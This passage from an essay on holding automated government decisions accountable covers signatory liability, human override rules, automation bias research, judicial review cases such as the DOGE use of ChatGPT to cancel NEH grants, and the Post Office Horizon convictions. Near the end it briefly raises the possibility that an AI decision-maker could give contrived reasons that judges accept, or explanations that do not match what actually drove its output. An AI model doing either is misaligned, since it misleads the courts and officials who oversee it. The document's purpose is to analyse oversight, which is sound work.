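If a proper check takes ten minutes, one official working an eight-hour day without breaks can do 48, and the department would need 42 officials to check all the machine's decisions.

An official's signature is evidence that a decision is right only if the official is less likely to sign a wrong decision than a correct one. If 5% of the scorer's 2,000 decisions are wrong, officials who read the files might refuse to sign 60 of the 100 wrong decisions and 38 of the 1,900 correct ones. Of the 1,902 decisions they signed, 40 would be wrong, or 2.1%. If officials signed everything, the error rate would stay at 5%.

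To review a machine's decision properly, the official needs time to read the file and information that distinguishes a wrong decision from a right one. Dutch caseworkers looking at an unexplained score did not have that information. The official's refusal must also stop the decision, as an engineer's refusal to seal the plans stops a building. Sales's similar test for lawful use of automation requires officials to exercise meaningful oversight, consider all the relevant data, and have the authority and competence to change the result.

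Finally, the official needs protection for refusing. In the example, 38 of the 98 refusals were mistaken, and if a manager punished those, officials would soon stop refusing even when they were right. In a related case in 2018, the first of its kind under the Senior Managers Regime, Britain's bank regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter of complaint.

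No single person can meet these conditions for 2,000 decisions a day, but one person could meet them for the system as a whole by reading 48 files a day at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the error rate and n is the number of files read. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the official has a 91% chance of seeing an error on the first day. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 38% in a day and 91% in a five-day week. This assumes that the official recognises an error on sight. Rare faults can also slip through: one that affects 1 file in 1,000 would escape a week's reading 79% of the time, so the official would need to pick some files deliberately from small groups of applicants. Even so, at this volume it makes more sense to certify that the system is fit than to sign each output.

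### Scapegoats, caution and the size of the penalty

A department could deliberately make a junior official its moral crumple zone by having them sign for a system when they can neither delay its launch nor pay for tests. The law should therefore require the signatory to be someone who can stop the system and controls the budget for checking it. It should do this without reducing anyone else's liability. In the TSB case, for example, the regulators fined the bank as well as the manager.

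Signatories with that much power may become too cautious. They gain little if homeowners get their grants sooner and lose a lot if the system fails, so they may reject a scorer that makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it would replace. According to Addleshaw Goddard, MPs appear to have heard evidence that worry about personal liability may be holding back some uses of AI in finance. Illingworth expects similar caution in government after the Adams ruling, with nervous officials passing decisions up to ministers who have no time for them. A reasonable-steps defence should reduce this caution if it compares the new system's errors with those of the old process.

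Managers also complain that it is unduly burdensome to answer for AI they don't fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect them to understand it. That seems right for a public authority. If a supplier's secrecy prevents any official from understanding a system well enough to sign for it, the department has a good reason not to buy it.

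No personal penalty can match harm on a national scale. Abarca's fine came to about 1.6 pence for each affected customer, and taking everything a senior official owned would barely raise that figure, so the state has to pay the compensation. The personal penalty only has to be large and likely enough to make the signatory insist on the tests, so it should be set in proportion to a salary and a career. Losing a licence, as Duncan and Gillum did, may frighten a professional more than a fine that regulators rarely impose. The penalty must also apply to people who have left the job. The public service penalties in Robodebt could not, but those in the British banking regime can. The PRA fined Abarca five years after the failure, when he had already left TSB.

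## Requiring a human who can override the machine

Even a diligent person can certify a scoring system without seeing the cases it gets wrong. Many laws therefore also require someone who can reject the machine's decision in individual cases. Legislators like this idea because it seems to combine a computer's consistency with a person's judgment. But reviewers can also overturn correct decisions, and may do so more often than they correct wrong ones.

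### European and Canadian rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Under the last exception, a government can pass a statute that lets a computer decide, provided the statute includes safeguards.

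The word "solely" weakens Article 22. If a caseworker clicks "confirm" under every score, the department can argue that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder to argue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan challenged her score, and SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score itself could be the automated decision. It relied on the German court's factual finding that banks drew "strongly" on the scores and that a poor one led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It also feared that applicants would otherwise lose the protection of Article 22.

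A housing department whose caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a low score would probably be making automated decisions under this ruling, even if the caseworkers sign the letters. The court did not say how often officials must depart from a score before their involvement counts. The Dutch data protection authority has tried to help organisations work this out in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which draws on guidelines, research and some court decisions.

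The current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse any output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

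These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to allow technical standards to be ready first. Even once it applies, Article 14 will cover only AI, so it would probably exclude simple automation like Robodebt's division, whereas Article 22 applies whatever the technology.

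Canada's rule on human oversight depends on the stakes. According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), federal agencies that use high-risk AI systems must have a person intervene during the process and a person make the final decision. European privacy law would let a parliament authorize full automation of such a decision if it added safeguards. Under the Canadian rule, the person making the final decision can still do no more than click to approve the system's score.

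### How often officials overrule the machine

From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. People in one group had no right to the regular employment programmes. A caseworker interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the group the software proposed. Tarkowski's *Poland* cites official data showing that caseworkers changed the group in less than 1% of cases. Later research put the figure higher, but still below 4%.

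Those figures leave out some caseworkers who overrode the computer indirectly, by adjusting the answers they typed in. A caseworker who thought a jobseeker needed a training course could choose answers that put that person in the right group. This may have helped the jobseeker, but the records would show that the caseworker agreed with the computer, so an auditor could not detect the override from them.

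Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. The score affects her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. Eticas audited VioGén from outside after the Spanish ministry did not take up its repeated offers of a free and confidential internal audit. A summary of findings in the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked.

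The effect of workload is more informative than the 95% figure, because workload should make little difference if officers kept the scores only because the scores were right. The summary also warns that officers without clear instructions on when to intervene may treat similar cases differently, so that a woman's protection depends on who takes her report.

### Why people go along with it

Automation bias can lead an official to do nothing because the system raised no alarm, or to follow its advice despite evidence against it. Both mistakes are more likely when the official doesn't have enough time to check the system's output properly.

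Agreeing is also easier to defend. Polish caseworkers had to write a justification only when they departed from the computer's choice. A caseworker is also more clearly at fault for rejecting a right score than for accepting a wrong one, which looks like the system's mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hesitate to overrule a recommendation for fear that it later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to question it.

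Some reviewers have no real authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic stopped exams, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Even a reviewer with time and authority needs evidence from outside the machine, such as a surveyor's report. The machine's own explanations are a poor substitute. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Green also cites experiments in which training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

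Wrong suggestions can mislead even experts who can examine the evidence themselves. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In the results published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

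Language models can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their accuracy averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o and should give wrong advice less often, but the trial gives no reason to think that people would be better at noticing it.

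Experiments with officials are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the three experiments, which had samples of 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants.

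In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made them more alert to discrimination.

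*‘Just like I thought’* found something similar among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

The Dutch results and the radiology results are compatible. The experiment with teachers put the contrary evidence in front of participants, whereas the radiologists had to find it in an image. The Dutch experiments also compared two sources of advice, so a participant who deferred too much to both would not have appeared biased towards machines. Together, the studies suggest that officials overrule a machine when they have their own reason to disagree, whether that is a surveyor's report or a prejudice.

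### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose a grant scorer decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Caseworkers review all of them. They catch 40% of the errors, but they also wrongly reverse 3% of the 950 correct decisions:

errors the caseworkers miss = 60% × 50 = 30

errors the caseworkers add = 3% × 950 = 28.5

total after review = 58.5

The review raises the number of errors from 50 to 58.5. The caseworkers are more than 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, but there are 19 times as many right decisions, so they introduce more errors than they correct.

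In general, review reduces errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. With these caseworkers, review helps only if the machine is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. The condition becomes harder to meet as the machine improves:

| Machine's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors after the same review | Highest f at which review still helps, if c is 40% |
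|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 58.5 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 35.7 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 30.6 | 0.04% |

When the machine makes only one error per 1,000 cases, caseworkers introduce nearly all the errors that remain after review. Catching more of the machine's errors would not make the review worthwhile. At 10 errors per 1,000, even caseworkers who caught every one would add more errors than they removed if they wrongly reversed more than about 1% of the correct decisions.

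The two rates may also change when the machine changes. The easy mistakes may disappear first, which would lower c. Caseworkers who have learned to trust the system may also reverse fewer decisions of any kind, which would lower both c and f. A department therefore cannot assume that a review that helped with last year's scorer will help with this year's.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. In the original example, caseworkers correct 20 errors and add 28.5, so the review is still worthwhile if the average error they correct does at least 1.43 times as much harm as the average error they add. Wrongly leaving a family in a cold house may well be that much worse than wrongly paying for someone's insulation. The department could therefore let caseworkers turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse. VioGén's rule has a similar logic, because raising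 a woman's score unnecessarily wastes some police time, while wrongly lowering it could leave her in danger.

### Override as cover for a bad system

Ben Green, a scholar of public policy and technology, thinks override rules can also do political harm. He examined 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk-assessment tool. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, but Green argues that a department can comply by having an official rubber-stamp them. Some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, which he argues officials tend to use badly. Some require "meaningful" oversight, but he says none of the policies defines the word.

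Much of his evidence about discretion comes from American courts. Judges there often override a risk score's recommendation of release and detain the defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Not every override is a mistake, since a judge may know something that the score leaves out, but the racial difference is harder to excuse.

Green concludes from this that override rules give governments a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system it doesn't trust on the grounds that a person will check the results. In *Loomis*, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but still allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would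 have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because judges have no use for a score that may never change a sentence, and if a score may change one, the court's worries about its quality still apply.

Override rules also shift blame onto lower-level staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the investigators. The chief said the software had not failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators served as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the people who had bought and sold the system. Austria's employment service, in Green's account, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

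The Polish system supports Green's case better than any of his American examples. The labour ministry had tuned its formula so that about 60% of unemployed people would fall into the middle group and 20% into each of the others. The law required help to suit each person's needs, but these shares reflected a decision about how to divide the money. A caseworker could move one jobseeker to another group, but because the ministry kept the formula secret, the caseworker could not discover the quota behind the groups, let alone correct it. The ministry could still point out that a person always made the final choice.

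Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved reliable, he would let the algorithm make most of the decisions, because too much human involvement could make them worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he would leave it to people alone.

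This is a strong argument against using an override to justify buying a bad system. It is a weaker argument against the override itself, because public approval of a system in advance does not help a homeowner whose house the register later misdates.

### Appeals and gross failures

An override gives that homeowner someone who can change the decision. Where Article 22 permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Review on request works much better than review of everything, because people who know a decision is wrong are more likely to ask for it to be reviewed.

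Suppose homeowners appeal 60 of the scorer's 1,000 decisions, and 20 of those 60 are wrong. The same mediocre caseworkers would correct 8 errors and add 1.2, so the total number of errors would fall from 50 to 43.2. At ten minutes a file, reviewing the appeals would take ten hours, compared with almost 167 hours for all 1,000 decisions. The caseworkers should do better than this on appeals, because the homeowner can send evidence the machine never had, such as a photograph of the date above the door.

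Green objects that a right to ask for review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. For example, Eticas found that only 35% of women in an unrepresentative sample knew their VioGén risk score, and nobody can challenge a score they do not know about. The authority can easily remedy this by telling people the result, the facts behind it and how to reach someone with the power to change it.

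An override can also catch rare but gross failures. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person, since it may not detect that they are unusual. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare tool to show wrong risk scores for some of the families reported to its hotline. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though departing from a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the details of the report and the family's records.

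Suppose an update makes the grant scorer read the wrong column of the property register, and 300 of the next 1,000 decisions are wrong. Caseworkers with the same catch and reversal rates as before would reduce the errors to 201. Since universal review removes 99 errors from a batch this bad but adds 8.5 to every normal one, it would reduce errors overall only if more than about one batch in 13 were this bad. But gross errors should be easier to spot than ordinary ones, and the first caseworkers to notice them can have the scorer stopped before the next batch, provided the department has someone to collect their doubts.

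A department can measure whether a particular override helps. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of how well human control works, and Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. The housing department could slip fictitious applications with known errors into its caseworkers' files and count how many of the errors they catch. A second official could recheck a sample of the decisions caseworkers had reversed. The department could also ask caseworkers to record their own decision before they see the score, which Green counts among the more promising ways to improve human judgment. If caseworkers then caught 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, so the department would need to repeat the test before relying on the result.

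## Challenging automated decisions in court

A homeowner whose appeal fails can still apply for judicial review and ask a court to rule that the refusal was unlawful. The homeowner has to find out that software was involved, show a right to sue, point to a decision that the court can review, and identify and prove a legal fault in it. The court also needs the power to order a useful remedy. A claim can fail on any of these points even if everyone agrees that the house dates from 1962.

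### Learning that a machine was used

Letters that refuse or withdraw money seldom mention software. In early April 2025, outsiders took control of grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, and cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. The letters to scholars, writers and institutions cited the president's agenda but gave no indication of how the grants had been chosen.

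Colleen McMahon (2026), the judge in the resulting lawsuit, set out what had happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had administered grants before. NEH staff had already rated the grants by their connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and related subjects. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked whether it related "at all to DEI", with an answer in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial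 house in Albany, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert tapes.

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. This evidence changed the result. McMahon had earlier held that the grantees had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority, but in May 2026 they won on that point.

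Few people could take a case that far over a loft insulation grant. In judicial review in England, judges seldom order public bodies to hand over documents and rely mainly on their duty to be candid. Claimants normally have to start within three months.

Public registers are supposed to let people find out how governments use AI without having to dig for it. Canada's federal government published one in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The entries cover each system's purpose, developer and data sources, although about a quarter omit the data sources. They contain much less about how officials use the output, what training those officials receive and how uncertain the results are. For example, a border-security tool called Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal information to rank possible matches for high-risk travellers.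 Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review those matches, and a traveller would need that information to argue that an officer had followed a match without thinking.

Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use in processing visa applications, does not appear in the register by name, though Das and colleagues allow that it may be listed under another description. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations have any entries. A lawyer could therefore read the whole register and still not know what to ask for. The researchers studied the register, not the systems themselves, so their results don't show that officials use the tools badly.

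From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require federal agencies and many companies to list in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. Homeowners will be able to learn from this that the department uses a scorer, but not whether it scored them. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have been free to make most significant decisions by computer alone if they inform the person and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which should include decisions where a caseworker only clicks "confirm".

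### Who may sue, and whether anyone decided

Courts usually hear only people affected by a decision, and someone secretly flagged by a system may never learn that they have a case. The Dutch system SyRI combined data from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities did not notify those it flagged. But Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect other people's interests, and a group of civil rights organisations did so, supported by a trade union federation. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether its intrusion into people's lives was justified. The government did not appeal.

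American courts are stricter about who can sue. Judge McMahon allowed grantees who had lost money to sue, and associations to sue on behalf of their members, but she had earlier dismissed their complaints about staff cuts and closed programmes at the NEH. By the same logic, a US court would probably hear a case from a homeowner who lost a grant, but not from a citizen who objected to an AI ruler in general.

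The claimant must also show that there was a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. After he paid, the office asked for more interest, explaining that an official had typed details into a template and had never seen the letter the computer generated. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the office had not decided to waive the interest, because to make a decision, a person must reach a conclusion in their mind and express it. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought that automated systems were making this view out of date, and that a letter any reader would take for a decision should count as one.

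Kerr's view is better suited to automated government. The majority's test lets an authority disown a letter because nobody thought about it, even though that may be the recipient's complaint. If courts applied the test to a computer-generated refusal, the homeowner might also lose the right to written reasons, because Australia's main judicial review statute attaches that right to "decisions". Parliament can solve this by legislating to treat the computer's output as the responsible official's decision, as many Australian statutes already do. The Robodebt inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, and the government consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025.

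Other courts have readily accepted that a human made the decision. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that it was unfair to use the Chinook software on his application. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and said it would review the decision for reasonableness whether or not AI had contributed. This approach at least gives the applicant a hearing. But the court largely accepted the officer's involvement without testing it, and if the officer had simply adopted what the software presented, a review of the stated reasons might not have revealed it.

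In the NEH case, people clearly made the decisions, but they were the wrong people. Congress had given authority over the grants to the agency's head. Michael McDonald, the acting head, tried to save some of them but conceded in an email to Fox, "It's your decision." DOGE staff rejected his advice, wrote the cancellation letters and typed his name at the bottom. He did not know that they had used ChatGPT. McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf". Legislatures that rely on holding a signatory liable should consider that McDonald knew little about what was sent in his name.

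### Finding something unlawful

Someone challenging an automated decision in court has to show that the decision broke a rule, not just that a machine made it. The rules that have worked best are old ones about privacy, equality and the limits of official power.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for using cameras that compared the faces of passers-by in Cardiff with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal agreed with him on three points. The force's policies left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. Its assessment of the effects on people's data was deficient. It had also never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court held that this did not excuse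 the police, because the duty to consider equality was their own.

Bridges only had to show that the police had not tried to find out whether the software was biased, which makes this ground especially useful to someone with no access to the system. But an authority can correct the fault with paperwork and tests. The court had found the use of the cameras proportionate, and the police later resumed using them under revised policies.

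Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further and set conditions for the algorithm itself. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and the algorithm sent some to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. In April 2019 the court held that public bodies may use algorithms, but that the rule an algorithm applies must be "knowable". Citizens and judges must be able to learn who wrote it, how it was developed, which data it uses and what it prioritizes, in terms they can understand, not only in code. That December the court added that a human must be able to check the output and confirm or reject it, and that the authority must prevent discrimination. Italy has since written these principles into its public procurement code.

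The Italian approach spares the teacher from guessing at the rule, because the authority has to explain it. This requirement works well for an assignment program whose rules people wrote, but it would be much harder to meet with a large neural network, because nobody wrote the rule the network applies. A strict judge could conclude that public bodies may not use such a network for these decisions, while a lenient one might accept a general description of how developers trained it.

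In the NEH case, McMahon found the cancellations unlawful because they penalised grantees for their viewpoints, discriminated on grounds such as race and sex, and came from people with no legal power to make them. The grantees could not count on the usual statute for challenging US agencies, because the government had argued in other cases that DOGE was only an advisory body and not an agency. They relied instead on the older principle that officials may not use powers that no law gives them. A government could create the same difficulty by running an AI ruler from an office that statute doesn't cover.

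The government also tried to attribute the classifications to ChatGPT rather than to itself. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen ChatGPT and written the question, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's answer and spared the grant.

### Getting evidence and reasons

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, although many statutes require them and courts often infer a duty where fairness demands it. A homeowner who isn't given reasons for an automated decision may misidentify what was wrong with it. Even if reasons are given, the fault may be impossible to prove when details of the system are protected as the supplier's trade secrets.

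Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it aimed to dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept the code secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district was also unwilling to fix individual mistakes, because correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. He wrote that if the secrecy was incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy was to overturn the policy, not to make SAS reveal its code. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores they could not verify.

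In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk score, the developer likewise refused to disclose how it weighted the factors. The state's Supreme Court thought it was enough that Eric Loomis could check his own questionnaire answers and the public records behind the score. It also required reports to sentencing judges to carry warnings about the tool, including one about its secrecy. Access to the inputs would help a homeowner whose house has the wrong date in the register, but not one whom the scorer marked down for applying late on a Sunday, because the time on the form would be correct.

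The Houston solution is better for public decisions because it makes the authority bear the consequences of choosing a secret system. The authority could have bought a different one, whereas the person affected by the decision had no say in the purchase.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the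 regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Under this ruling, a housing department might have to tell the homeowner, "You would have received the grant if your house had been built before 1980." The homeowner would then see that the department had the wrong date. The right covers only decisions that count as automated, a category the same court had widened in the SCHUFA case. It also helps only if the explanation is true. A language model's account of its own reasoning may not match what drove its answer, so a court should ask the department to rerun the application with the date changed.

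### What the court can order

People who win in court do not always get back what they lost. McMahon declared the NEH cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify everyone affected, but she did not order it to pay. US law sends most claims for money under a government contract to a separate court, which cannot grant the kind of order she made, so grantees might need a second lawsuit. An interim order had stopped the agency from spending the money on something else. But the ruling came 13 months after the cancellations. The philosopher Katalin Balog had taken leave from teaching for a fellowship due to run through 2025, and she did not win until after that year had ended.

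Lawsuits also help few of the people a faulty system harms. Suppose the grant scorer decides 100,000 applications and wrongly refuses 3,000 of them. If 1% of those homeowners sue and win, 30 get their grants and 2,970 do not. The department may find it cheaper to settle with the 30 than to repair the scorer.

Automation can, however, make it easier to bring everyone into one case. McMahon could rule for the whole group of about 1,400 grantees because the same few people had used the same process on all of them. The government objected that she would have to examine each grant to see whether it concerned DEI. She answered that it made no difference whether the DEI label was right, because the label alone had led to cancellation. If a thousand caseworkers had made the decisions, lawyers would have struggled to show that the same thing had happened to everyone. Group claims are therefore unusually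 well suited to challenging decisions by AI rulers, in countries that allow such claims.

### When courts presume that the computer is right

Courts can also make a faulty system more dangerous. Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system used by the British Post Office, sometimes showed shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

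Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants could try to produce such evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that contained it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

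The presumption can be harmful even if a system is nearly always right, because prosecutors do not pick cases at random. Suppose that each month, software wrongly reports a shortfall at 10 of 10,000 branches and correctly reports one caused by theft at another 10. The software is right about 99.9% of branches, but prosecutors look only at the 20 with a reported shortfall, and half of those have no money missing.

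Each court also saw only one defendant, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. The pattern became clear in court only after 555 people sued together. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

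The legal presumption that computers work correctly remained after the Post Office convictions were quashed. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming it in January 2025, and it was still in force when the call closed in April. A housing department that prosecuted a homeowner for fraud based on its software's records could have relied on the presumption, as the Post Office did.

Requiring proof that the computer was "working properly" would not be enough for AI, because a system can run as its developers built it and still have learned to give lower scores to people who apply on Sundays. The prosecution should have to show how often the system is wrong in cases like the defendant's, and disclose its known faults without the defence having to guess what they are.

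### A decision-maker that knows more than the judge

Even with full evidence, judges do not decide whether a policy is wise. The Houston judge who was troubled by secret scores still rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissal. He reasoned that the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. Judges are especially reluctant to second-guess experts. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the US Supreme Court told courts to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

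An AI ruler could make that reluctance permanent. Suppose it ends insulation grants in a coastal town because it predicts that floods will make the houses uninhabitable within 20 years. Its earlier forecasts have been more accurate than any human hydrologist's, and no judge could tell whether this one is right.

The judge could still ask whether the law allows the system to consider flooding, whether residents had a chance to respond, whether the system used the right map, and whether it treated a neighbouring town with the same risk in the same way. The judge could answer these questions without understanding floods better than the system does. The NEH case was decided on questions like these. Even if ChatGPT had identified every DEI project correctly, the cancellations would still have been unlawful, because nobody had given DOGE the power to make them. Knowing more doesn't give a system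 legal authority, so courts could still carry out this part of judicial review under a very capable AI ruler.

Courts would find it harder to keep reviewing whether a decision was reasonable. A court could appoint an expert, but if no human can follow the forecast behind a decision, the expert would have to be another AI system. A second system would help if it came from a different developer and the judge could compare the two systems' records, but it would help much less if both had learned the same mistake from the same data. Alternatively, the court could require officials to justify the decision in terms a judge can follow, and annul it if they can't. This would sometimes block a correct decision, but that seems acceptable when the state wants to take away someone's home or liberty.

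A capable system might also learn which reasons judges accept, as human officials do. Courts sometimes catch officials giving reasons that aren't their real ones. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. McMahon relied on that case when she insisted on seeing how DOGE had really chosen the grants.

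She found out from emails, spreadsheets and the sworn testimony of Fox and Cavanaugh. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he regretted that people might have lost important income. He said no, because he thought reducing the federal deficit was more important. The answer was unwelcome, but he had to account for his conduct. If an AI ruler had chosen which grants to end and had written and sent the letters, there might have been no such emails and nobody like Cavanaugh to question. The court would have needed the system's prompts, its logs and a working copy of the version that made the decisions, and the law would have had to require the government to keep them before anyone thought of suing.

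## Whether citizens can judge a ruler more capable than they are

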